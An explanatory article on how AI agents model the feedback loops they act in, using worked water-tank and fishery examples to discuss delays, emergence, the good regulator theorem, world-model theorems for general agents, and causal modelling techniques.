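# Feedback loops in AI decision-making: how agents model the systems they act in, and why unexpected effects emerge

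## What is a feedback loop, and what does it mean to model one explicitly?

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a change in one quantity affects others that in turn change the first. When a shop raises the price of umbrellas, it sells fewer, its stockroom fills up, and it lowers the price again to clear the stock. Companies and public bodies now give such decisions to AI agents, software that repeatedly observes a situation and acts on it to set prices, reorder stock or advise on government policy. The agent is part of the loop because its actions change what it observes later, often after a delay and through people and other programs that react for their own reasons. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, describes both AI systems and the societies around them as complex systems, where interventions often have unintended side effects. Much of the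 research is about how far a good representation of these loops protects an agent from such surprises, and which surprises remain anyway.

### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

The vocabulary comes from system dynamics, a discipline that the engineer Jay Forrester founded at MIT in the 1950s. Its practitioners build and simulate models of changing systems. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which it rises or falls. The water in a bathtub is a stock, and the tap and drain control its flows. Martinez-Moyano (2026), in *Modeling the dynamics of complex systems*, points out that stocks change only through their flows, which gives a system inertia and a kind of memory. A plugged bath, for example, keeps its water after the tap is turned off.

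A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when each person who hears a rumour can pass it on to others. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating on in a cooling room and off once the room is warm. In older texts, these are called positive and negative feedback, but the names don't mean that the result is good or bad.

Most systems contain both reinforcing and balancing loops, and which one dominates can change over time. Early in the life of a rumour, nearly every listener is new, so the number of people who know it keeps doubling. Later, most listeners have already heard it, so the same amount of gossip produces hardly any new spreaders. People follow the same rules of behaviour throughout, but the balancing loop comes to outweigh the reinforcing one as the stock of people who haven't heard the rumour runs down. This shift in loop dominance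 can mislead anyone who extrapolates, and any program that learns from past records, because data from the first week contain almost no trace of the loop that will dominate in the fourth.

Another element is delay, the time between an action and its effect on the stock, or between a change and someone observing it. In a shower with a long pipe, for example, a bather turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further and gets scalded. Martinez-Moyano lists several causes of delay, including production lead times, slow reporting, habit, and the time institutions take to approve things. Delays make decisions respond to outdated information. A balancing loop that would steady a stock if it acted at once can then make the stock swing more and more widely.

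### The tank

Some arithmetic shows how. A tank stands 20 units below its target level, and nothing leaks. Every week an agent reads the gap, e, which is the target minus the level, and places an order. An order shows up in the reading three weeks after the agent places it. A negative order sends surplus back, with the same wait. If the agent always orders a fraction k of the current gap, then

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−2)

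so next week's gap is this week's gap less whatever the agent ordered two weeks ago.

With k = 1, the agent orders the whole gap each week. In week 0 it orders 20 units. In weeks 1 and 2 nothing has arrived, so the gap is still 20 and the agent orders another 20 each time. In week 3 the first delivery closes the gap exactly and the agent orders nothing, but 40 more units are already on their way, and once they arrive the tank is 40 units over its target. By then the agent has started sending water back, and it goes on to send back too much for the same reason.

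| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap if the agent orders the whole gap | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −20 | −40 | −40 | −20 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Gap if it first subtracts what is on its way | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By week 14 the tank is 140 units over. Each swing is roughly twice the size of the one before, and nothing outside the loop has disturbed the tank since the start.

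The agent in the second row has the same readings and the same delay, but it also tracks the supply line, meaning everything it has ordered that has not yet arrived. Each week it orders the gap minus the supply line. That comes to 20 in week 0 and 20 − 20 = 0 in weeks 1 and 2. The delivery shows up in week 3 and closes the gap as soon as the delay allows.

The other remedy is to order only a fraction of the gap each week. The equation is a standard one in mathematics, and Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0* gives the exact limit for its simplest form, crediting earlier authors. With a lag of d weeks in the equation (k in the title), the gap dies away if and only if the fraction ordered lies between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). For the tank, d = 2 and the upper limit is 2cos(72°), or about 0.62. An agent that orders half the gap each week stays within the limit,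 but the tank still swings around its target: it is 15 units over in weeks 6 and 7, 11 under in week 12, and 8 over in week 17. An agent that orders a fifth of the gap hardly overshoots, but it needs eight weeks to get within one unit of the target. The limit falls as the lag grows, to about 0.15 at d = 10.

So an agent that doesn't model its supply line can stay stable by reacting slowly, and the longer the delay, the more slowly it has to react. Modelling the supply line removes the instability without slowing the agent down. People leave out the supply line too, most famously in the beer game, a classroom simulation of a distribution chain.

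### Explicit and implicit models

An explicit model is a representation of the system, such as the tank equation, that someone can inspect and run separately from the agent's choices. An implicit model is knowledge of the system that is contained in an agent's behaviour, or in the numerical weights of its neural network, and that nobody has written out. Suppose an engineer trains a network on ten thousand simulated tanks and rewards it for steady levels. The network may well learn to order 20 units once and then wait. Its policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, would then take the supply line into account, but the engineer would find no variable named "supply line" in the network. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) describes the knowledge in a trained network as implicit, distributed across its weights, hard to trace, and in general impossible to restate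 as logical rules. AI researchers also speak of a world model, which is anything that predicts the next state of the environment from the present state and an action. A world model can be explicit or implicit.

People also use implicit models. *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic would unfold is running a model, but one whose assumptions are hidden and whose consistency is untested. In Epstein's view, the real choice is whether to make the model explicit.

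The most obvious benefit of modeling a feedback loop explicitly is that people can inspect the model. A reader of the tank equation can point to the term e(t−2) and ask whether deliveries really take that long. Inspecting a model with hundreds of variables requires software. *Compositional System Dynamics* (Li, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) encodes system dynamics diagrams as data, so that a program can search them for feedback loops and delays, or compare two versions of the same model.

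An explicit model also lets people simulate actions that nobody has yet tried. They can set k to 1 in an equation without flooding a real tank. Martinez-Moyano says a model that has passed its tests can serve as a laboratory for designing government or management policies. Epstein adds that a modeller can sweep through a huge range of parameters to find thresholds, such as the tank's 0.62, and he does not see how anyone could do that with a mental model. An engineer can also run a trained network by connecting it to a simulated tank and watching what it orders, but the simulated tank is then an explicit model that someone had to build.

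The remaining benefit of an explicit model is explanation, which is the benefit most easily confused with prediction. The equation attributes the growing swings to the structure of the loop, in which new orders take no account of earlier ones, rather than to the supplier or the weather. This explains the swings even when the equation can't be used to forecast them. Epstein compares this to plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but doesn't predict when the next one will happen.

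None of this makes an explicit model correct. Its errors are merely easier to find.

### Emergent effects

The swings in the tank arise from the interaction of the tank, the supplier and the ordering rule, each of which is simple and steady on its own. They are an emergent effect, meaning a pattern of the whole system that no single part shows or is meant to produce. Traffic jams and market crashes are more familiar examples.

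Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) is the most useful philosophical attempt here to define emergence exactly. He considers a system of small parts whose states change from one moment to the next according to a rule. A large-scale feature of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule, the starting state, and any outside influences, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step and looking at the result. In strong emergence, by contrast, the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts. Bedau finds that idea "uncomfortably like magic" and can point to no thriving science that uses it.

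Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads in all directions, throwing off debris. The rule and the starting pattern completely determine whether it grows for ever, but the only known way to find out is to run the game. The pattern settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that a shortcut is impossible, but the evidence for this is that no one has found one.

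The tank does not qualify by this standard. Its swings surprise whoever wrote the ordering rule, but Matsunaga's formula shows in one line, with no simulation, that they will grow. Engineers can predict some unexpected effects with algebra and rule them out in advance, while others appear only when someone runs the system or a copy of it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, uses a looser test and calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the low-level principles. That is closer to ordinary speech, but it makes emergence depend on the observer's expectations. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, instead tightens Bedau's version by requiring that the large-scale feature also be compressible, meaning that it can be described more briefly than by listing what every part is doing.

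Writers on language models mostly mean something else by "emergence". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an "emergent ability" as one absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats a standard example, three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Later work found that some of these jumps become smooth curves under a more gradual measure of success, though researchers dispute how many. Krakauer and colleagues hold that sudden jumps on a benchmark have little to do with emergence in the scientific sense, which requires a new and shorter description of how the system works inside. Havlík takes the opposite view, that the abilities arise from cooperation among simple units in a highly nonlinear network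 and so are emergent in the same way as phenomena in physics or biology.

Feedback loops raise a separate issue, whoever is right about that. An emergent ability appears in an AI model as its makers enlarge it, whereas an emergent effect arises from the system in which a model acts. Such an effect needs no new ability, as with the agent that flooded the tank, which ran on a single line of arithmetic.

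### Why effects go unanticipated

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton published an essay, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", on why deliberate action so often has results the actor did not foresee. He distinguished unanticipated results from undesirable ones, since some surprises are welcome. Among the causes he listed were ignorance, error, and what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", where someone wants the first result so badly that they don't consider the later ones. He also noted that a public prediction can change the behavior it describes.

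Merton was writing about people. For an agent that works from an explicit or implicit model, it is more useful to sort the causes by what is wrong with the model, which gives three cases.

The loop may be missing from the model altogether, as the supply line was for the first tank agent. Planners can leave out other causal paths in the same way. The review *The application of system dynamics modelling to environmental health decision-making and policy* describes how wells dug in South East Asia to protect people from diarrhoea caused by dirty surface water led to the largest exposure to arsenic in groundwater in history. It also describes how British homes that became more airtight to save energy trapped more radon, a radioactive gas. Running more simulations does not fix such an omission. Adler (2026) observes in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* that a new strategy or institution can appear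 in a conventional stock-and-flow model only if the modeller included it as a possibility beforehand.

Or the loop is in the model, with the wrong strength, delay or direction. Suppose the second tank agent keeps its supply line but its model has deliveries showing up after two weeks instead of three. In week 2 it strikes the first order off the list as delivered, reads a gap that is still 20, and orders 20 more. The gaps then run 20, 20, 20, 0, 0, −20, 0, −20, 20, −20, 40, and from there they grow by about a third each week. The swings of the agent with no supply line at all grow by only about 15% a week. A model that is nearly right can therefore do more damage than a cruder one. (An agent that struck orders off on receipt, instead of by the calendar, would have escaped.)

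Sometimes even a correct model cannot predict the outcome. Weakly emergent features can in principle be predicted by simulation, but Bedau points out that simulating a system open to the outside world would require knowing every accidental influence in advance, which nobody does. Prediction is harder still when the system is chaotic, so that tiny measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless, or when it has tipping points, thresholds beyond which it does not return to its old state. A wider model helps when a loop is missing, and better data helps when a loop is misjudged, but neither is enough when the model is already right. Safety then has to come from precautions that do not depend on the forecast.

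## Must a capable agent contain a model of its environment?

The tank agent that ordered a fifth of the gap each week did its job, though slowly, without keeping a record of its supply line. Several researchers have tried to prove that an agent can't be very good without a model. How far their proofs succeed depends mostly on how many different goals the agent has to achieve. An agent with one fixed job may need nothing we would call a model, but one that can carry out almost any multi-step instruction in a small, unchanging world must have learned how that world works. Most AI agents in use fall between these two cases.

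### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They use "regulator" to mean anything that keeps a system's outcomes steady, such as an airport control tower or a brain. They concluded that a regulator must build a model to succeed, and that a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

The proof covers much less. In a simple example, a heating controller sees the day's weather and picks a setting, and the weather and setting together determine the indoor temperature. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each temperature. Entropy is zero if the temperature is always the same, and it grows as temperatures spread out. If on cold days the controller sometimes picks a setting that gives 20 degrees and sometimes one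 that gives 17, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two temperatures is more common overall. So a controller with the lowest possible entropy produces a single temperature for each kind of weather. It might still choose at random between settings that give the same temperature, but Conant and Ashby set such controllers aside as "unnecessarily complex". That leaves a rule that assigns one setting to each kind of weather, which they call a model.

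A three-line lookup table is a model by that definition. So is a controller that never changes its setting, if the building is so well insulated that one setting suits all weather. A controller that holds the room at a constant 50 degrees also qualifies, because entropy measures how much the temperature varies, not what it is. The researcher John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calls the paper's opening "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics. He adds that the proof relies on an unstated assumption that the regulator observes the system perfectly. Another critique, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, describes the result as correct but trivial.

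*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the proof to regulators that see only part of the system, and limits the conclusion to behaviour. The theorem constrains which action follows which input, but not how the regulator produces that action. A commenter on the paper objects that a room thermostat holds whatever temperature the user sets without modelling or learning anything.

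### Two repairs

Wentworth's own repair does constrain what the regulator stores internally. Suppose a night dispatcher reads road and weather reports and leaves a note for the morning shift, which learns only at dawn what it has to deliver. The note should be as short as possible while still allowing the best decision for any delivery. Suppose also that any difference in how likely the various road conditions are would change the best plan for at least one possible delivery. Then the note has to record the probability of each road condition, given the reports, and nothing else. Those probabilities are a model of the roads in the ordinary sense, and the regulator has to store them.

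The conditions are strict, because the regulator must decide optimally, keep no unnecessary information, and face a sufficiently varied set of possible tasks. The setup also has no feedback loop, since the morning's deliveries don't change the roads the dispatcher read about.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, include the feedback loop between agent and environment. The agent acts, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's internal state. An observer decides which combined states of agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combined states that the pair never leaves once inside it. The observer can then treat each of the agent's internal states as a belief that the environment is in one of the conditions paired with that state in the set.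 Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently, meaning that after each reading, the new belief includes every condition that the old belief and the reading together allow.

The slow tank agent's only internal state is its latest reading, but an observer can credit it with the belief that the gap is what the reading shows and that the orders on their way lie within certain limits. The theorem holds for every good regulator, but the model now belongs partly to the observer and may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Most systems lie between these extremes. Virgo and colleagues decline to conclude that a designer must start by building a model.

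### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that designers should not start with a model of the environment. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots made of parallel layers, each of which links perception directly to action, with no central description of the world. The robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Brooks held that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again doesn't need to remember where the furniture is, and what it sees is never out of date.

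This approach has trouble with delays. An agent can use the world in place of a model only for what its sensors currently show, and the tank's sensors don't detect water that has been ordered but hasn't arrived. An agent without memory can either react slowly, as the fifth-of-the-gap agent did, or use another sensor that counts orders in transit.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, have a version of the same dispute. A model-based agent learns to predict what its actions will do and uses those predictions to plan, while a model-free agent learns directly which actions tend to lead to reward. Accurate models of real systems are hard to learn, so model-free training looked like a way to avoid that difficulty, and it has produced agents that handle a wide range of tasks.

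### General agents contain world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently general agent must contain a model of its environment. They assume only that the agent succeeds at many goals, regardless of how it works or was trained.

The environment has a finite number of states. In each state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model here is a list of approximate values for all these probabilities, which is enough to simulate the environment.

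The simplest goal is to reach some state or take some action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such goals is a goal of depth n. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can meet its goal either by repairing a machine step by step or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

The agent is a policy that chooses an action given a goal and the history so far. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best policy would get the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time.

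The proof consists of a procedure for reading the probabilities off the agent's choices. Suppose an outsider wants to know how often pulling a certain lever opens a hatch. The outsider gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- start with action A, then pull the lever 25 times and have the hatch open at most k times;
- start with action B, then pull the lever 25 times and have the hatch open more than k times.

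The agent can't influence the hatch except by pulling the lever, so its best option is to choose the more likely alternative, and its first action shows which one it chose. The outsider repeats the question with k = 0, 1, 2, and so on. If the hatch opens one time in ten, the chance of more than one opening in 25 pulls is 73%, so a competent agent starts with B when k = 1. The chance of more than two openings is only 46%, so it starts with A when k = 2. The outsider divides the value of k at which the agent switches by the number of pulls, which gives an estimate of 2/25, or 0.08. By asking such questions about every state, action and outcome, the outsider can reconstruct the whole list without looking inside the agent.

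Each pull uses up two sub-goals, one for returning to the lever and pulling it and one for what the hatch does. With the opening action, 25 pulls make a goal of depth 51. Richens and colleagues show that the estimate can miss the true probability P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals, and greater depth can make up for much lower reliability. An agent that achieves 10% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 451 needs as accurate a model as one that achieves 90% of the best possible rate at depth 51.

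They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The recovery worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But each agent had learned a model and planned with it, although the procedure used only its choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but not how well it would work on a large network trained without one.

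### Short-sighted agents

The theorem requires n to be greater than 1 because an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step need not know any of the probabilities, as Richens and colleagues prove separately. It only has to know which action is best for each target, and that action can be the same whether its chance of success is 1% or 99%. In the extreme case, all actions have identical effects, so every choice is optimal and the agent's choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

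The tank is close to that extreme. An order takes three weeks to show up in the reading, so for any goal about next week's level all orders are equally good. A perfectly short-sighted agent could order any amount at all and still score full marks while the tank flooded. (Some researchers propose short-sighted training as a safety measure, for different reasons.)

This partly reconciles the theorem with Brooks's robots, which mostly reacted to what was in front of them. Richens and colleagues rule out an agent that reliably achieves many long-range goals without having learned, in some form, what its actions lead to. Training such an agent without an explicit model therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning one.

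### Rare events

The error bound is much looser for rare events than it looks. This is what it permits for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1:

| True probability | Permitted error at depth 51 | Error as a multiple of the probability | Permitted error at depth 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.2 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 2.1 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 6.7 | 0.0007 |

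For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the permitted error at depth 51 is nearly seven times the probability. This is because a hatch that opens once in a thousand pulls stays shut through all 25 pulls about 97.5% of the time, so a competent agent bets that it will stay shut. An agent that assumed the hatch was welded shut would make the same bets. An optimal agent gives the same answers for any probability below about 2.7%. The agent would have to handle goals more than 2,200 steps deep to reduce the permitted error to one in a thousand.

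The bound limits how inaccurate an agent's model can be, and some agents must know more than it guarantees. An agent that was competent at every goal of depth 51, for example, would have to judge correctly which of two rare events is likelier, unless the two were nearly equal. But the proof requires competence only at a small set of goals, and Richens and colleagues accept that there can be rare transitions an agent doesn't have to learn. A competent agent may therefore know nothing about them. This matters for feedback because a bank run or a failed pump is rare in the record but can set off a reinforcing loop that never appears under ordinary conditions.

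### Randomness, partial sight and changed conditions

The original theorem covers only agents that see the whole state and never randomise. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions, but requires a randomising agent's failure rate to be below one half. An agent that always chose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would give no information about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker, with the permitted error rising from 0.06 to about 0.14 for the one-in-ten hatch with 25 pulls and δ = 0.1.

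The result for partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent can wander at random until it happens to pull the lever 25 times, and can succeed without ever knowing that it did. Its only real decision is the opening bet, which requires the probability. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in such a world could be optimal while knowing nothing about that world. He also suspects that rewarding speed might make the result false. Both conditions are normal in practice. For example, the proof doesn't cover a stock-control agent whose owner scores it on what the database records by the end of the quarter.

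Cifuentes also weakens the theorem's requirements. The original question about 25 pulls, written out in full, lists more than 33 million sequences of openings and failures. He uses questions that compare only two sequences, such as one opening in a single pull against a long run of failures. With these questions, the error also shrinks faster as the goals get deeper, for agents that don't randomise.

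An earlier theorem concerns changes in the environment rather than new goals. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which keeps making good decisions when conditions shift in many different ways must have learned an approximate causal model, which records which variables influence others. Planning alone does not require such a model. Suppose web searches for umbrellas and sales of umbrellas always rise in the same week. An agent can plan well from this correlation alone, but if someone then buys advertising that drives up the searches, the agent has to know whether searches cause sales.

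Richens and Everitt simplify their analysis by assuming that the agent's decision does not influence the environment. That assumption suits a program that labels images, but they state that their theorem does not cover tasks where an action changes the later state of the environment. Their causal diagrams also contain no loops. The theorem therefore supports the general idea that robust agents need causal knowledge, but does not show that they must know the feedback loops they are part of.

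### Do real systems meet the assumptions?

The 2025 theorem does allow actions to change the environment, so it bears more directly on feedback. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

The assumption that the environment has finitely many states is the least troubling in principle, since one can round a water level to the nearest litre, but the number of states can still be enormous. A warehouse with 100 products, each at one of ten stock levels, has 10^100 states, and no agent will visit more than a tiny fraction of them or learn a separate probability for each.

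Fixed probabilities are a stronger assumption, because customers and rival sellers learn from what the agent does. A modeller can restore the assumption by including their habits and plans in the state, but then the agent no longer sees the whole state. The tank's state must also include the orders still on their way, because its next reading depends on them. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, including this supply line, so it doesn't cover the tank agent's mistake of failing to account for those orders.

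The requirement that every state be reachable rules out anything irreversible, such as a bankruptcy, an extinct fishery or a tipping point. The proof needs this requirement because the agent has to return to the lever 25 times, so it offers no guarantee about an event that can happen only once.

The theorem does not apply to a pricing program that only maximises profit, however good the program is, because it has a single goal. An agent built on a large language model comes closer to the agent in the proof, because users can give it many different goals in plain words. Researchers would still have to measure whether it is reliable over enough long goals for the theorem to apply.

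### Why an implicit model is hard to inspect

Richens and colleagues see a safety benefit in their result. If every capable agent contains an accurate model, overseers could extract that model to check the agent's plans, and it would improve as the agent became more capable. For now, overseers can't extract anything close to the explicit model they would want.

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan or where the network stores it. To extract it, overseers need a list of the environment's states in advance and an agent that accepts complex either-or goals about those states. The result is a table of probabilities that they could use to simulate the environment. The table doesn't label stocks, delays or feedback loops, and its relative errors can be largest for the rare events overseers most want to check.

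Overseers would also want to know where the agent is wrong. The tank agent had a model, but the model's mistaken delivery time of two weeks instead of three caused the damage. The guarantee is only that good performance implies accurate knowledge, and it weakens as performance drops. Richens and colleagues do show that the same procedure recovers an agent's mistaken model if the agent acts almost optimally according to that model, but this assumes that the agent has a model and follows it. They leave procedures for larger systems to future research.

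## How can feedback be modelled explicitly?

Overseers can't yet read a usable model out of a trained agent, so anyone who wants an explicit model has to build one or fit one to data. The techniques fall into five families, and a small fishery shows how they differ. Let F be the tonnes of fish in a lake and H the tonnes that boats catch each year. Then

F(t+1) = F(t) + 0.5·F(t)·(1 − F(t)/1000) − H

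The lake can feed 1,000 tonnes of fish. When there are few fish, the stock grows by half each year, and this percentage falls as the lake fills. Growth peaks at 125 tonnes a year, when the lake holds 500 tonnes.

With a catch of 120, growth matches the catch at two levels, 600 and 400. 600 is stable, because growth exceeds the catch just below it and falls short just above it. 400 is a threshold: below it, growth is less than the catch and the fish die out. With a catch of 130, growth never matches the catch, so no level is stable. Yet a stock that starts at 500 tonnes shrinks by only 5 tonnes in the first year, which a manager could easily blame on bad weather.

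### Causal loop diagrams and simulation

The quickest technique is to draw a causal loop diagram, which joins the names of variables with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means the two variables change in the same direction, and a minus sign means they change in opposite directions. In the fishery, more fish produce more young, which is a reinforcing loop. More fish also cause more crowding, which slows growth in a balancing loop. An arrow runs from the catch to the fish, but none runs back, so the catch isn't part of any loop. Modellers draw these diagrams from interviews, documents and expert opinion, without fitting anything to data. An agent can use a diagram as a checklist of side effects to consider before it acts.

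An agent can't use a causal loop diagram to choose between a catch of 120 and a catch of 130, because the diagram is the same for both. Binder, Vox and colleagues point out in *Developing System Dynamics Models from Causal Loop Diagrams* that such a diagram doesn't contain enough information to describe a model uniquely, so software can't turn it into a simulation without further facts about the system. The reverse is easier, and software by Li and colleagues can derive a causal loop diagram, including its signs, from a stock-and-flow diagram.

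A stock-and-flow model supplies the missing quantities. The modeller writes an equation for each flow, here growth and catch, and takes the numbers 0.5 and 1,000 from surveys or adjusts them until the simulation reproduces past records. The agent can then try out each catch before choosing one. Starting from 500 tonnes, the simulation gives:

| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
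| Fish with a catch of 120 | 500 | 525 | 547 | 564 | 577 | 586 | 591 |
| Fish with a catch of 130 | 500 | 475 | 446 | 410 | 353 | 242 | 0 |

With a catch of 130, the stock drops below 400 in year 17, and after that it is too late to return to a catch of 120.

The simulation's reliability depends on the accuracy of its numbers. Peak growth is a quarter of the growth rate times the lake's capacity, so if the true rate is 0.47 instead of 0.5, growth peaks at 117.5 tonnes and the supposedly safe catch of 120 empties the lake too. To be sure that 120 is safe, the modeller has to know the growth rate to within about 4%. Chance also matters, because a few bad years could push a stock near 400 tonnes across the threshold. Li and colleagues note that modellers can run the same diagram with random events in place of smooth flows.

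### Which loop drives the behaviour?

A simulation shows how a system behaves but not which loops cause that behaviour. *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much each loop contributes at each moment. After every step of the simulation, software recalculates each equation, changing one input at a time by the amount it actually changed and keeping the others at their old values. Suppose z = 2x + y, and x rises from 5 to 7 while y rises from 4 to 5. Then z rises by 5, of which x alone accounts for 4, so the link from x to z scores 4/5. A loop's score is the product of its links' scores, with a minus sign if the loop is balancing. Its share is its score divided by the total for all loops, ignoring signs. A loop or group of loops is dominant if its share is at least half.

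In this first version, merging two flows into one changed the scores even though the model behaved identically. Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein corrected this fault in *Improving Loops that Matter*. They also showed that in a model with a single stock, the shares depend only on how strongly each loop responds to a small change in the stock. In the fishery, one extra tonne of fish adds 0.5 tonnes a year through breeding and removes F/1000 tonnes a year through crowding. At 600 tonnes, the balancing loop has 55% of the influence. The loops are equal at 500 tonnes, and below that the reinforcing loop dominates, with 56% at 400 tonnes and 71% at 200.

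A reinforcing loop therefore drives the decline from 500 tonnes. Each tonne lost reduces breeding the next year, so the decline speeds up. An agent could use this analysis to find the loop it most needs to weaken, or to check that a simulation gives a plausible result for a plausible reason.

It couldn't use the shares to tell a safe catch from a fatal one, because they depend only on the amount of fish. A constant catch has no score, although it decides whether the fish survive. Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein acknowledge that their method suits models whose behaviour comes mainly from loops, and works less well when outside forces dominate. The method also gives every loop a score of zero when nothing is changing, as in a lake that has settled at 600 tonnes.

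### Causal graphs

A stock-and-flow model requires an equation for every flow. Researchers who use causal graphs often want to know only the effect of one action, which they try to estimate from records. In a structural causal model, each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and random noise, and the graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. To predict what happens if the government fixes the catch at 130, the modeller replaces the equation for the catch with the number 130 and computes the other variables from the remaining equations.

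Ordinary causal graphs don't allow cycles. According to Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, the standard rules for deciding from a graph which variables are independent depend on this restriction. Solving the equations in order also depends on it, because if fish affect growth and growth affects fish, neither variable can be computed first. Replacing a variable's equation likewise requires that no path lead from that variable back to itself.

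Modellers usually handle a feedback loop by unrolling it over time, with a separate copy of each variable for each year. The fish stock in 2030 determines growth in 2030, which helps determine the fish stock in 2031, so no arrow points back in time. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) gives the general condition that every loop must pass through at least one time lag. For physical systems in which influence takes time to travel, Kalinin regards any cycle at a single instant as an artefact of leaving time out of the model.

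Unrolling removes the cycle from the graph, but the feedback still affects the data. Suppose the authorities have for years set the catch at a fifth of the stock. In a year with 650 tonnes of fish they allow 130, and 634 tonnes remain the next year. In a year with 550 tonnes they allow 110, and 564 remain. An analyst who compares catches with later stocks finds that each extra tonne caught is associated with 3.5 more tonnes of fish the next year, although catching it removes one. Adding the current year's stock to the regression doesn't help, because the stock exactly determines the catch, so the regression can't separate their effects.

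*Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (Desai, Parimi and Singh, 2026) shows that ordinary regression on data from a running feedback loop can get the sign of an effect wrong. An instrument, which is something that changes the action but has no other connection with the outcome, recovers the right sign. For example, storms can serve as an instrument for fishing if they keep boats in harbour without harming the fish. An agent that learns from its own past decisions has the same difficulty, since it made those decisions in response to what it observed.

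Unrolling is sometimes impractical, for example when fish prices and catches adjust to each other within days but the records are annual. *Cyclic structural causal models* keep the loop and require all the equations to hold at once. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) considers these models appropriate when the modeller cares only about the equilibrium or takes measurements less often than the fastest loop completes a cycle. For the fishery, the equations reduce to 0.5F(1 − F/1000) = H.

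*Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) stresses that such a model may have one solution, several or none. An intervention can turn a model with a unique solution into one with several or none. With a catch of 120, the fishery model has two solutions, 600 and 400, and the equation doesn't indicate which one the lake will approach. With a catch of 130, it has none. An agent could treat the lack of a solution as a warning, but it would not learn that the fish would last about 30 years, or that from year 17 on, cutting the catch back to 120 would come too late.

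A cyclic model can mislead even when it has a unique solution. Desai and colleagues point out that such a model gives the level where a loop would settle, but not whether the loop gets there. In the water tank from earlier, the only solution is a gap of zero, whatever fraction of the gap the agent orders each week, so the model makes the same prediction for the agent that ordered a fifth of the gap and the one whose swings kept growing. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) adds that different dynamics can produce the same distribution of outcomes at equilibrium, so we can't always tell them apart by observing settled systems.

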